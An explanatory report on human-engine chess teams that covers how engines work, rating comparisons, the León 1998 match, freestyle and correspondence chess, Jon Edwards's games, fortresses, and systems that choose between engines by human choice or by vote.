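# Human-engine teams in chess and the value of human direction in competitive play

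## Chess engines, ratings and the forms of human-engine play

A human-engine team in chess is one or more people who consult chess programs during a game and then decide which move to play. Players often call such a team a centaur. The practice reached public competition in 1998, when Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-ranked player, met Veselin Topalov of Bulgaria in León, Spain, each with a computer beside him. Open online tournaments followed from 2005. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, the main international federation still permits engines. In the early years, a person with an engine could often beat an engine playing alone. Engines have since become far stronger than any human, and people now often say that the person adds nothing. Whether that is right depends on what the person does, what one compares the team with, and how one measures playing strength.

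### What an engine does

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move, usually with a score. Its two main components are the search and the evaluation function. The search builds a tree of continuations from the legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on. The evaluation function scores the position at the end of each branch. By convention, 0.00 means equality, a positive score favours White, and one unit is worth roughly a pawn. The program then works backwards through the tree, keeping the highest score where White is to move and the lowest where Black is to move, on the assumption that each side picks what suits it best. The score that reaches the starting position is the engine's evaluation, and the move leading to it is the engine's recommendation.

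A typical middlegame position offers about 30 legal moves, so a complete search eight half-moves deep (four moves by each side) would end in 30^8 positions, or about 656 billion. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Kasparov in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second, according to *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010), and would have needed about 55 minutes to get through them all. Engines therefore leave out most of the search tree. Alpha-beta pruning abandons a move once a single reply shows it to be worse than an alternative already found. This loses no accuracy, and in the best case it cuts the number of positions to around its square root. Modern engines also reduce their search of moves that merely look unpromising, so they can miss a strong move that looks poor for its first few half-moves. A reported search depth of 40 therefore doesn't mean that the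 engine has examined everything within 40 half-moves.

Engines supplement their search with an opening book and an endgame tablebase. The book holds moves that people or programs worked out beforehand, sometimes 20 moves deep. The tablebase holds the exact result, with best play, of every position with seven or fewer pieces. An engine can only estimate the value of positions that neither covers.

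The way engines produce those estimates has changed. Programs of the 1990s added up values their programmers had assigned to pieces and positional features. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned its evaluation by playing against itself, and it beat Stockfish, the leading open-source engine. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project usually known as Leela, follows AlphaZero's design, in which a large neural network proposes moves and estimates the result, and a comparatively small search tests the proposals. Stockfish kept its fast, deep search and replaced its hand-tuned evaluation with a small neural network. The two engines can therefore disagree about a position because they are built differently.

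Human players lost ground to these programs over about a decade. Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the rematch a year later. In 2003 he drew 3–3 with Deep Junior and 2–2 with X3D Fritz, as ChessBase's *Chess Metaphors* (2010) recounts. Then the results became lopsided. Britain's Michael Adams managed one draw in six games against Hydra in 2005, and Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 in 2006, according to Chess Daily News' *Doesn't compute*. Kasparov thought such matches held little interest before 1994 or after 2004, because computers had gone so quickly from too weak to too strong.

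### Elo ratings, and why human and engine lists do not match

Chess organisations express playing strength as an Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. At the time of the León match Kasparov had a rating of 2825 and Topalov 2740, so d was 85. Then 10^(−85/400) is about 0.613, and E is 1/1.613, or 0.62. Over six games the formula gives Kasparov 3.7 points. The expected score is not the chance of winning. A player could score 62 points in 100 games with 62 wins and 38 losses, or with 24 wins and 76 draws. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99.

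The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating in a group would not change any prediction. A rating therefore has meaning only within a pool of players who have played one another, directly or through common opponents. Hardly any recent games connect the pool of grandmasters with the pool of engines.

This makes the gap between the best engine and the best human hard to state. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) puts Magnus Carlsen first in December 2026 with 2804, 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura. TechSpot gives Stockfish about 3653, which is about 849 points above Carlsen. CCRL, a group of volunteers who test engines against each other, has higher figures. Its *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 and Leela at 4080 when games begin from the shuffled starting positions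 of Fischer random chess. Stockfish 18 is rated 264 points lower, at 3829, on a CCRL list that uses another set of starting positions, called Chess324.

Depending on the list, Stockfish is rated between 850 and 1,290 points above Carlsen. Taken at face value, the smaller gap means Carlsen would score about three-quarters of a point in 100 games, and the larger gap means one point in roughly 1,700. The best human would almost never score against a top engine, but nobody has played the games needed to say how rarely. Comparisons within one list are sounder but still limited. For example, Stockfish's 13-point lead over Leela is smaller than the 21-point margin of error on Leela's rating. Correspondence chess has its own rating pool, so subtracting an engine's CCRL rating from a correspondence player's rating does not show what the player adds.

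### León, 1998

Kasparov called his format advanced chess and said its aim was "to create the highest level of chess ever played", with the engine guarding against tactical blunders while the player concentrated on strategy. Crowther (1998) reports in *The Week in Chess 188* that the match ran from 9 to 13 June and that each player had an identical PC with the engine Fritz 5, the database program ChessBase 7.0, and opening and endgame databases. Each had one hour for all the moves of a game, and the audience could watch the variations the players were checking. Topalov won the first and fifth games, Kasparov won the second and fourth, and the other two were drawn. After the 3–3 tie, Kasparov won a play-off at very short time limits, without computers.

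A month earlier Kasparov had beaten the same opponent 4–0 at rapid chess without engines. Hartston (1998), in *Chess*, reported the same score in a column of 7 May. Kasparov concluded that the machine had nullified his advantage in calculating tactics.

The third game of the earlier match, in Sofia, fits that explanation closely. Topalov was a piece ahead but short of time, and a quiet pawn move would have won. He captured a pawn with his rook instead and resigned after Kasparov's reply, as The Independent's *Games* showed. Even a brief engine check would have prevented the mistake. But the two match scores are weaker evidence than they look. By the Elo formula, Kasparov was expected to score 2.5 points out of four in Sofia and 3.7 out of six in León. He scored 4 and 3. The Sofia result, achieved without engines, was further from expectation, and a shortfall of 0.7 points over six games in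 León could easily be chance. The Sofia games were also faster, at 25 minutes a player.

The León games show that consulting an engine had drawbacks. Crowther thought that Kasparov used the computer more than Topalov did, and that this probably put him in time trouble in the first game and made him lose the fifth, which he could have drawn and where he would have done better to play the position himself. On the second day Kasparov waited several minutes for the program to evaluate a line, then gave up and chose his move by intuition. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 1999, Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1. The Independent remarked that Anand operated the software quickly and that Karpov was much less comfortable with it, but a single match cannot show how much of the result came from skill with the software and how much from strength at chess.

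The León match could not show whether a person with an engine was better than the engine alone, because both players had Fritz 5 and nobody played against the program on its own.

### Four ways to play

Later events varied two things, who decides the move and how long they have to decide it.

| Format | Who decides the move | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chess | One player, who may consult an engine | An hour per player for the whole game in León |
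| Freestyle chess | Whatever the entrant prefers: a person, a group, or an engine with nobody intervening | One sitting, on the order of an hour a side |
| Correspondence chess (ICCF) | One player, with any engines and databases | Commonly 30 to 60 days for every ten moves |
| Engine-only play | The program | On CCRL's lists, from 2 minutes plus a second per move up to 15 minutes for every 40 moves |

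*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) distinguishes advanced chess, in which a single player uses an engine to extend their own analysis, from freestyle chess, in which a team coordinates several engines and sometimes several people. The paper leaves open whether advanced chess ever joined player and engine as closely as intended, or whether the human still decided alone, with a computer available. Crowther's description of Kasparov giving up on the program and trusting his intuition suggests the latter, at least some of the time. Freestyle became the better-known format after two amateurs running three computers won the 2005 event. In current news, "freestyle chess" usually refers to an unrelated format in which games start from randomised positions and engines are not allowed.

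In correspondence chess, the rules on engine use depend on the organiser. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines even in its world championship, where nearly all games now end in draws. The US Chess Federation and the website Chess.com forbid them in their correspondence events. Under ICCF rules, a game can last more than a year, and a player can leave an engine running on a position overnight and try something else the next day. That much time removes the difficulty Kasparov had in León.

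People are involved in engine-only play too, but before the game. Programmers write the engine, and testers pick the hardware, time limit and starting positions. "The engine alone" means nobody intervenes once play has begun.

There is little evidence that Kasparov coined the word "centaur", though many writers credit him with it. O'Toole (2026), in *centaur / reverse centaur*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced it to an internet newsgroup in December 2001. One member wrote of "Centaur/Advanced chess" as if readers would know the term, but another asked what it meant. In February 2003 the *New York Times* reported that ChessBase's website had a "Centaur Room" for people who wanted to play together with their computers.

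### Measuring what the team gains

The claim that human-engine teams are strong can mean two different things, and Ciancarini and Pareschi give a formula for each. Let P(H) be the performance of the human alone, P(A) that of the engine alone and P(H+A) that of the team. Augmentation is the team's gain over the unaided human:

P(H+A) − P(H)

Synergy is the team's gain over whichever member is better alone:

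P(H+A) − max(P(H), P(A))

Some invented ratings, all assumed to come from one pool, show how far the two can diverge.

| Human | Engine | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2800 | 2600 | 2900 | +100 | +100 |
| 2800 | 3600 | 3600 | +800 | 0 |
| 2800 | 3600 | 3550 | +750 | −50 |

The team in the bottom row would score almost 99 points in 100 games against its own human member, but only about 43 against its own engine. The engine would therefore do better without the person, which the first result alone would not show. The same pattern appears outside chess. Ciancarini and Pareschi take the distinction between these two comparisons from Vaccaro and colleagues, whose 2024 meta-analysis of experiments with humans and AI systems found that people did better on average with AI help, but that the combinations did no better on average than the better member alone.

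The middle row shows the result when the person plays every move the engine recommends. Augmentation is then enormous, and the person has contributed nothing to the choice of moves. A player who always defers, and loses no time doing so, cannot fall below zero synergy, so negative synergy means that the human overrode good moves or used the team's time badly. Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that as engines' lead over humans grows, an override has fewer chances to improve a move and just as many chances to spoil one.

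Synergy is harder to measure than augmentation because it requires a fair measure of how well the engine plays alone. A team that runs three engines on expensive hardware should be compared with the same setup playing under the same clock without human intervention, rather than with one engine on a laptop. Tournaments seldom include a matching engine-only entrant.

Human direction, meaning human control over what an AI system does in a contest, takes three forms in human-engine chess. People can choose the moves, by accepting or overruling the engine's recommendations. They can choose and configure the system, including the engine, the hardware, the opening book and the lines it spends time analysing. They can also set its aims and limits, such as whether a draw is good enough in this game, how much risk to accept in pursuit of a win, or when to stop analysing and move.

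A correspondence player who never overrules the engine still decides which engine to run and for how many hours. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that the useful human contribution has shifted from choosing individual moves to selecting, tuning and governing the systems. If they are right, the measured value of the human depends partly on who set up the engine used for comparison. A team that wins because its human picked better settings shows positive synergy against an engine on its default settings. That advantage disappears if the solo engine uses the same settings, even though a person still had to find them.

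## How the human chooses the kind of position to play

In correspondence chess, someone has to decide what kind of game to play before engines can help much. Jon Edwards, a retired American university administrator who became the ICCF's 32nd world champion in 2022, has described this decision in detail. Most of the evidence is therefore a winner's account of his own games, although the engine scores and the results provide some check on it.

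### From the opponent's past games to an opening

Players in the world championship final have about a month to study their opponents before play starts. Edwards told Carter (2022), in *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, that he played through every game his opponents had played, by correspondence or at the board, and charted where each new game was likely to go. Databases make this practical by letting a player look up how often an opponent has reached a position, how engines evaluate each opening move, and which other games had the same pawn structure.

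The human looks for a position that the opponent will probably enter and may handle badly. In a 2016 qualifying game against Arild Haugen, engines recommended a pawn move on move 9. Edwards retreated a knight instead, because Haugen had faced that retreat before and Edwards could predict his next two replies. Haugen repeated them, and Edwards had a sequence of pawn advances ready. By his own account, the advances didn't yet win, but they gave him active play. He won the game and reached the final.

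Players also rule out openings during preparation. Edwards wanted to start his games with the queen's pawn, but gave up after spending days looking for an advantage against one popular defence and finding none. With Black he abandoned his favourite defence, the Kan Sicilian. It had served him well in over-the-board games, but he thought it risked a loss against opponents with engines.

### Forcing lines and fixed pawns

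The human next chooses how much freedom to leave the opponent. In a forcing line, each move leaves only one or two acceptable replies, usually because a piece is under attack or a capture needs answering. The search tree is narrow, so an engine can often follow it to the end. If the line ends in a draw, the engine shows 0.00 and the opponent only has to copy the engine's moves.

*USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) describes two of Edwards's own games with Black. Thomas Schwetlick chose a forcing line that Edwards had already defended to a draw three times. Schwetlick's first new move came on move 23, and by then the engines all showed a clear path to a draw for Black. Against Francisco Pessoa, Edwards himself chose a long series of exchanges that left White no winning chances, because he was happy to draw with Black.

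Edwards advises players who want to win to keep most of the pieces on the board and aim for a fixed pawn structure, in which the two sides' pawns block each other for dozens of moves. This gives the player time to regroup the pieces behind the pawns. He recommends such positions even when the engine shows 0.00, the same score as in a forced draw, because the opponent may have to find 80 more good moves before the game ends.

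### The horizon problem

Slow positions appeal to a human with an engine because the engine can search only so far ahead, a limit players call the horizon. An event beyond the horizon affects the engine's score only if the evaluation function can detect its early signs.

An engine can miss even a forced win that lies beyond its search depth. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Stockfish 14 on Plaskett's Puzzle, a composed position in which White can force checkmate. At a depth of 30 half-moves, the engine evaluated the position as 2.84 pawns better for Black. In a corrected version of the puzzle, the mate takes 30 half-moves, but Stockfish found it only at a nominal depth of 37 because its search is selective. Delaying moves cause similar trouble. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a study of AlphaZero, included a position in which Black can postpone checkmate with many pointless moves. Most engines have to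 calculate these moves, while a person can see that none of them helps.

A slow plan is harder still, because nothing in it is forced. Suppose each side has just three sensible moves at every turn of a 37-move plan. Even with perfect alpha-beta pruning, the engine would have to examine about 3^37 positions, or 4.5 × 10^17. At 100 million positions a second, roughly the speed Edwards gives for his servers, that would take about 143 years. Engines save some of this work by reusing results when different move orders lead to the same position, but they can't search such a plan in full.

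A person can work backwards by imagining an arrangement of pieces that would win, then looking for a route to it. The engine can check whether that arrangement really wins, even if it would never have suggested playing for it.

### Cruzado Duenas: a choice between two endings

Edwards describes the following two games in his 2023 article *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. Against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, he played White and reached a position analysed in a 2014 opening book. For White's 21st move, the book gave only castling, which leads to an ending with an extra pawn. Engines of the time also preferred castling.

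Edwards judged that ending a dead draw. Each side would have a queen and one bishop, with White's bishop confined to light squares and Black's to dark squares. Black could therefore block White's pawns on dark squares, where White's bishop could never attack the blockers. The engines counted White's extra pawn as an advantage, but it could not get past the blockade.

He instead moved a rook to b5 (21.Rb5), offering to exchange it. Four moves later the two sides had equal numbers of pawns, so on a simple count White had done worse than by castling. But one of White's pawns now had no enemy pawn in its way, and after the queens came off, each side still had a rook as well as its bishop. A rook attacks squares of both colours, which made a blockade on dark squares much harder to hold. White's king crossed the board into Black's position, and Black resigned on move 77.

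The article gives no engine scores for the two moves, and Black may have made later mistakes that helped Edwards. His reasoning is still a good example of what a person could add. He knew that one type of ending tends to be drawn and another offers real winning chances, so he chose between them without needing to calculate 56 moves.

Such knowledge can also mislead. In a 2026 engine tournament, Leela defended an ending with the same pieces, a rook and an opposite-coloured bishop each, against an engine called Reckless. In *Where was LCZero blunder?*, a post to a computer-chess forum, Jouni recalled that everybody watching had called it a draw, but Reckless gave checkmate on move 118. Another member went back through the game with a recent version of Stockfish, which evaluated the position as winning for White as early as move 55.

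### Osipov: a plan that ran out of moves

Edwards's game against Sergey Osipov, a Russian finalist, is the most ambitious example of the method. Edwards chose the Glek variation of the Vienna opening because Osipov had met it once before and played it inaccurately, and because it keeps the pieces on the board behind a fixed pawn structure.

By an engine's evaluation, Edwards gave up White's usual small advantage to get the structure he wanted. A copy of the game posted by jacksontomas in *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American* includes the engine's score for each position up to White's 72nd move. The score fell from +0.13 to −0.22 on move 3, when White played the move that defines the Glek variation, and it stood at −0.38 after 14 moves.

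By move 27 the pawns were largely locked, and Edwards had a plan in four steps:

1. Threaten to advance White's b-pawn, so that Black would prevent it by pushing the neighbouring a-pawn to a4.
2. Attack the pawn on a4, so that Black would have to defend it by moving the b-pawn from b6 to b5.
3. Force that pawn on to b4.
4. Force it on to b3, where it would be stuck.

The left side of the board would then be sealed. White's king could shelter there while both rooks moved to the right side to support a pawn advance that would break open Black's position. Edwards's engine confirmed that the final arrangement won for White, but it did not find the plan.

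The first step took two moves. For the second, White had to bring a knight and a bishop to attack a4 without letting Black open the position anywhere else. Black's pawn reached b5 on move 71. Edwards counts 37 moves for this step, starting from Black's previous pawn move on move 33. During one long stretch, more than a dozen possible moves had the same engine evaluation on every turn.

The count mattered because of the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Black's pawn move to b5 reset the count, but Edwards estimated that the third step would take more than 50 moves, so Osipov could have waited and claimed a draw. Edwards instead exchanged pawns and advanced in the centre, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

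Edwards told Carter that an engine can't make the choices such positions call for. The game supports the weaker claim that a plan can guide a player's choice when a dozen moves have the same score. But the plan in this game may not have improved White's chances of winning. The score stayed between −0.24 and +0.41 throughout the second step and was +0.03 once the step was complete. Edwards takes this as a sign that the engine did not understand the position. It could equally mean that the engine was right and the position was a draw all along. Edwards spent thousands of hours on the game and never found a win.

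The forum post gives another reason for the same doubt. In older games, according to the post, people spent dozens of hours trying to prove a win with an engine such as Fritz 10, and Stockfish 15 quickly refuted their analysis. Edwards got his two wins in the final because one opponent entered the wrong move by mistake and another abruptly resigned his remaining games, not because of long-term planning.

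### What neural networks changed

In late 2022 Edwards still called computers "miserable planners". In his 2023 article he wrote that neural-network engines had changed everything, and that humans' main remaining hope might be to press small advantages by long manoeuvring in fixed structures. He had also checked his old correspondence games with the new engines and found serious errors in almost all of them.

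*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of results in classical chess, dates the change to September 2020, when Stockfish 12 became the first official version to evaluate positions with a neural network. Players had sometimes doubted engine scores in closed or strategic positions, but the new version removed almost all of that doubt. The Osipov game began in 2020 and lasted about two years, so both players could have used the newer engines for most of it.

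A neural network makes an engine's search horizon matter less, without removing it. Developers train the network on positions that a strong engine has already scored, over 100 billion for Stockfish 18. From these it can learn that certain pawn structures tend to favour one side in the long run. The engine can then use that knowledge in its score without searching 40 moves ahead. Such long-term knowledge was much of what an experienced human used to supply.

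### Fortresses

Engines' clearest remaining weakness is in judging fortresses, positions in which one side has much less material but has closed every way in, so the other side can't make progress. An engine evaluates the extra material as an advantage that will eventually win. Searching 30 moves ahead doesn't correct this evaluation, because the stronger side can shuffle its pieces for as long as the fifty-move rule allows.

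*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports a game in which Leela, running a network trained for the paper, drew against Stockfish by building a fortress from a lost position. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish evaluated its advantage at 7 pawns. For more than 100 moves, its score stayed above 3, which the paper equates with a winning chance of over 99%.

*Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes another such game, from April 2025, in which Stockfish's evaluation showed a practically certain win. Leela gave up its queen on move 47 to set up a fortress, and the game ended in a draw after 132 moves. McShane, an English grandmaster, says humans can easily see that White's queen and rooks have no way in. Stockfish still won the match.

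That result helps explain why the weakness has lasted. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that every change to Stockfish must pass a long series of games between the old and new versions. Fortresses are rare, so code that detects them has seldom strengthened the engine enough to justify the added complexity. The essay also says Leela does no better on such positions, but Leela's play in these two games shows that it sometimes does.

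The gap is narrowing. Stockfish's developers say that version 18, released in January 2026, evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions". Version 19 followed in September and gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18, according to Stockfish's announcement, which doesn't report a separate result for fortresses. A test in the March 2026 forum thread *The bleeding edge Stockfish seems to have a tactical improvement* shows how brief the errors can now be. One member gave Crystal, an engine derived from Stockfish, a composed position that White can draw. After two seconds Crystal evaluated Black as winning by 3 pawns, but within 45 seconds it had settled on 0.00. An error that disappears in under a minute is of little use to a correspondence player, whose opponent may run an engine for days.

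Fortresses that engines misjudge even after a long search can still matter. A player who trusts a score of +7 may exchange pieces into a position that can't be won, and a player in trouble may overlook the only way to hold. But in both games against Stockfish, the idea came from Leela. A correspondence player running both engines would have seen a warning in the gap between their scores, and would then have had to work out which score to believe.

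## How the human chooses between engines and directs their search

During a game, the human decides which engine to trust when engines disagree and which positions the engines should analyse next. Players in the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2007 described both tasks in detail, and their methods varied a good deal.

### ZackS: two people, several engines

Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, amateurs who won the 2005 event under the name ZackS, explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). Their US ratings were 1685 and 1381, ordinary for club players and far below a grandmaster's. They used three PCs, usually running Shredder 8 on one and Fritz 8 or Junior 7 on the others.

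The players began with a list of candidate moves, usually three or fewer. Some came from their experience of similar positions, and others were moves that several engines recommended. Each player then analysed a few of the lines. When one found a strong continuation, they examined it together and compared the engines' evaluations, mainly those of Shredder and Fritz.

Comparing engines' evaluations required knowing how each engine behaved. If a program tends to overrate attacks, its +0.5 in an attacking position may indicate a smaller advantage than another program's +0.3. Cramton and Stephen counted this knowledge among their main strengths but gave no examples. In *Freestyle tournament*, the German correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel (2006) wrote that the new engine Rybka was often right when it sacrificed pawns, but that it lacked knowledge of some endgames and handled attacks on the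 king poorly. He preferred Fritz 9 for those attacks.

In their win against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, Cramton and Stephen rejected the quiet pawn move h3, which almost every engine recommended on move 23. They moved their queen instead, because they expected Dobrov to advance his central pawns and thought he would now have to put his own queen on a worse square first. Four moves later Fritz 8 still rated Black's position as better, but by move 34 almost any engine showed a forced win for White. The queen move may have contributed little to the win, since they played h3 one move later anyway and thought Dobrov's position might already have been lost by move 18.

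### Flying Saucers: one person, one engine

Dagh Nielsen, a Danish mathematician with an international rating of 2163, won the fifth tournament in 2007 under the name Flying Saucers. *Freestyle Chess* (Nickel, 2007) includes Nielsen's account. He worked alone and used only one engine, Rybka, which he ran on two computers with different settings. A borrowed four-core computer showed only the best line, and his own two-core computer showed the best two to four lines.

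The settings matter because an engine that has to rank several moves can't search as deeply in the same time. It needs an accurate score for each move, so pruning saves less work. Nielsen's faster machine therefore searched more deeply, while the slower one showed him how many moves were worth considering. If the second-best move scored far below the best, he had little reason to consider alternatives.

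Nielsen accepted that a second engine might find a strong move sooner, but he thought it would add little for someone who already knew which lines their own engine neglected and which positions it misjudged. ZackS could notice a problem when two engines disagreed, whereas Nielsen had to recognise it from experience.

His notes on a preliminary game against a team named Averell give an example. By move 23 the game looked like a draw by repeated checks. Nielsen knew that Rybka, like most engines then, misjudged endings with only kings and pawns that were still many moves away. He also had two pawns against one on the left side of the board, which often wins such an ending. So he searched for a way to exchange the remaining pieces and found one that began with a rook check on move 28. Averell could still have drawn on move 25 but chose the wrong continuation, and Nielsen won.

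Nielsen also beat ZackS in the final. On move 16 ZackS pushed the pawn in front of its own king two squares, and Rybka evaluated the push favourably. Nielsen considered it well known that Rybka overrated such pushes, and he had checked his reply several moves earlier. He suspected that ZackS had trusted the score. One game isn't enough to show whether using one engine is better than using several.

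### Lobanov: a move that seems to lose a piece

An engine can reject a move for days and then recommend it once a person has played out the line. Edwards gives an example from his win against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, in a tournament that began in 2017. After 11 moves Edwards, with White, could play 12.Bd3, which aims a bishop at the pawn on h7 next to Black's king. Players and engines had long dismissed the move because of this reply:

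12.Bd3 Qb6 13.Na4 Qa5+ 14.c3 Nxd4 15.Bxd4 b5

Black now attacks the knight on a4, which has no safe square. But White can play 16.Bxh7+, giving up the bishop as well. After 16...Kxh7 17.Qh5+ Kg8, White castles. White has now lost a bishop for a pawn, still has a knight under attack, and has no immediate threat. But castling has brought a rook to f1, and it can reach the h-file in two moves and join the queen in an attack that leads to checkmate. In the longest line Edwards gives, the decisive move is 24.Bc5, which cuts off the king's escape.

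24.Bc5 is the 25th half-move, counting 12.Bd3 as the first. Modern engines can search that far, but they search unpromising moves less deeply and search them at full depth only if the shallower search gives a good enough score. Because 12.Bd3 seems to lose a piece, it gets only the shallower search. Later in the line, 16.Bxh7+ and castling look bad too.

As an invented example, suppose an engine searches to a nominal depth of 30 and subtracts four half-moves for each of those three moves. It stops after 18 half-moves, seven short of 24.Bc5. If a person plays the line out to 16.Bxh7+ and starts the engine there, 24.Bc5 is only 16 half-moves away. Castling is the only one of the three moves still to come, so the same engine can look 26 half-moves ahead.

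Edwards says that his engine kept rating 12.Bd3 poorly for days. When he made it analyse the position after 16.Bxh7+, it showed that White was winning, but only at very high depth. He had good reason to try the sacrifice because he had published a book about bishop sacrifices on h7 in 2011. In the game, Lobanov saw the danger after 14.c3, gave up a knight for two pawns instead, and lost in 56 moves.

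The problem also occurs in plans without sacrifices. In a 2014 game against Trygve Hagen, Edwards advanced a pawn to a5, brought a rook out to b4 and walked his king to c1. Engines also rated this plan highly, but only when analysing positions much later in the line.

In both games Edwards supplied an idea and the engine tested it, and he did not have to overrule its final evaluation. However, the evidence is his own account, which doesn't name the engine or give its scores. Both games began before Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, so a current engine might find 12.Bd3 without help.

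### Dividing machines and time

A team with several computers has to decide what each one should do. In 2006, Nickel advised players to keep an engine running on the PC connected to the game server and to use the others to jump ahead to critical positions. He reported that the 2007 finalists arranged their computers in various ways.

| Team | People | Engines and machines |
|---|---|---|
| Flying Saucers | One | Rybka on two machines, one set for depth and the other for alternatives |
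| Ciron (Nickel himself) | One | Rybka on a borrowed eight-core machine; usually Rybka again on a two-core machine, to check its proposals and his own; Shredder and usually a further engine in the background |
| Etaoin Shrdlu | Three | Rybka as the main engine, with four others for ideas or particular positions, on about eight machines |
| The Wizard of Os | A few strong players | Mainly Rybka and a variant of it, on three machines |

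Nielsen used the fewest machines of the four but finished ahead of the other three. He didn't think hardware decided the event, and Nickel ranked hardware below opening preparation and chess knowledge.

Time limited players more than hardware did. Players in these events had an hour each, plus 15 seconds a move, and Nielsen spent 29 minutes on a single move against Averell. He believed that big swings were rare in computer-assisted games, so it was worth using time early to get a position where only his side had winning chances. ZackS gained a small lead on the clock against Dobrov by playing prepared moves quickly, then used the extra time to test which plans worked.

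Players who directed their engines could also gain a small time advantage over opponents who let an engine play alone. Nickel pointed out that an engine playing alone often wasted time on obvious moves, such as recapturing a piece. It also used its opponent's thinking time to prepare a reply to the move it expected. He advised players choosing between two nearly equal moves to play the less expected one, so that the engine would have to restart its analysis.

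In correspondence chess, computing time becomes the limit. Edwards had two servers for his 16 games in the world championship final. He says his engine runs took five days or more for every move during his long manoeuvres against Osipov. If each run occupied one server, the 42 moves from move 30 to move 71 took at least 210 server-days. Two servers provide about 1,460 server-days over two years, or about 91 per game if shared equally. Edwards could use more than twice that share on one part of one game because others, such as the forced draws against Schwetlick and Pessoa, needed much less.

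### What the human costs the team

Human deliberation takes time that an engine could spend searching. ZackS had this problem against an opponent with the handle Rentner2. In one game they spent a long time on a possible knight sacrifice without reaching a clear conclusion, then chose a bishop move that left them close to defeat. In the next game they had the better position and their opponent was short of time, but they argued about how to continue, missed the best move, and their position was soon only equal. Nickel thought two people would usually do better than one, provided they had practised together and did not debate simple decisions.

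People also make mistakes when entering moves. In the 2007 final, a mouse slip decided the game between Rodo and Hercules01 in Rodo's favour. Both had qualified with engines playing automatically, then switched to human control for the final because they feared the other teams' special preparation. An engine connected directly to the server can't make a mouse slip. In his tie-break, Nickel lost the internet connection to his borrowed eight-core computer and played on without it.

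A more serious risk is that the human chooses a bad move over a good one. *The "Dreihirn"* (Althöfer, 1985) describes an experiment that makes such choices easy to trace. In Althöfer's format, called 3-Hirn ("three brains"), two chess computers each propose a move and a person picks one. If the computers agree, the person has to play their move. Ingo Althöfer, a German mathematician and club player, used two mid-range machines, Mephisto II and Mephisto III, against eight club players. His team won 7 games and lost 13.

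In one of the losses, Mephisto II proposed a knight move on move 28 and Mephisto III proposed a queen move. Althöfer chose the knight move, overlooking a queen sacrifice that led to checkmate, and resigned five moves later. The queen move would have left the position unclear. Three moves earlier, a rook move would have won directly, but the format kept him from playing it because neither computer had proposed it.

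Whether overruling an engine pays depends on how often the person is right and on what each outcome is worth. Let p be the probability that the human's move is better, g the expected points it gains if so, and l the expected points it loses if not. Overruling the engine helps on average when

p > l / (g + l)

If a good override turns a draw into a win and a bad one turns a draw into a loss, each changes the score by half a point, so the person must be right more than half the time for overriding to raise the expected score. If a good override gains only 0.05 points on average and a bad one still loses half a point, the person must be right more than 91% of the time. Having an engine examine the move first, as Edwards did with 12.Bd3, reduces the average loss because the engine will catch most simple blunders. An hour-long game leaves less time for this check. Etaoin Shrdlu chose an unusual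 fourth move against Nickel to avoid familiar lines, and realised a move later that they were getting a slightly worse position.

### Letting software choose between engines

Althöfer meant the human in 3-Hirn to be temporary. He wanted a program to make the final choice but didn't yet know what rules it should follow. In 1988 he tried the simplest rule, tossing a coin whenever two programs disagreed. This team scored 8–8 against one of the programs and 8½–7½ against the other, for a total of 16½ out of 32. He later estimated that a human choosing between the programs was worth about 200 Elo points. A gain that large from the coin would have meant an expected score of about 24, though 32 games are too few to rule out a small gain.

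The human-led version became strong as the programs improved. Althöfer (1998) reports a 5–3 win over the grandmaster Artur Yusupov in shuffle chess, where the pieces start on randomised squares. Althöfer chose from lists of several moves by each program. The programs did not play Yusupov on their own, so the result does not show how much of the team's strength came from Althöfer.

Software can choose between engines' moves better by majority vote than at random. In *A System-Design Outline of the Distributed-Shogi-System Akara 2010*, Hoki, Yokoyama and colleagues describe their method as 3-Hirn without the human. It combined four programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board. They tested each program and the vote over 1,000 games against Gekisashi, one of the four. The best single program, Bonanza, scored 62%, and the vote scored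 73%. By the Elo formula, the vote was about 88 points stronger than Bonanza.

The four programs' vote shows positive synergy with no human on the team. Some of the gain may come from extra computing, since four programs searched instead of one. Hoki and colleagues also found that spreading a single program's search over eight computers let it score more than 70% against the same program on one. A person coordinating these four programs would have to beat the vote, not just Bonanza, to show value of their own.

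Akara also automated part of the human's clock management. It normally spent three minutes on a move, half that when all its programs agreed, and up to twice that when they all disagreed. In October 2010 the system beat Ichiyo Shimizu, one of the top female professionals.

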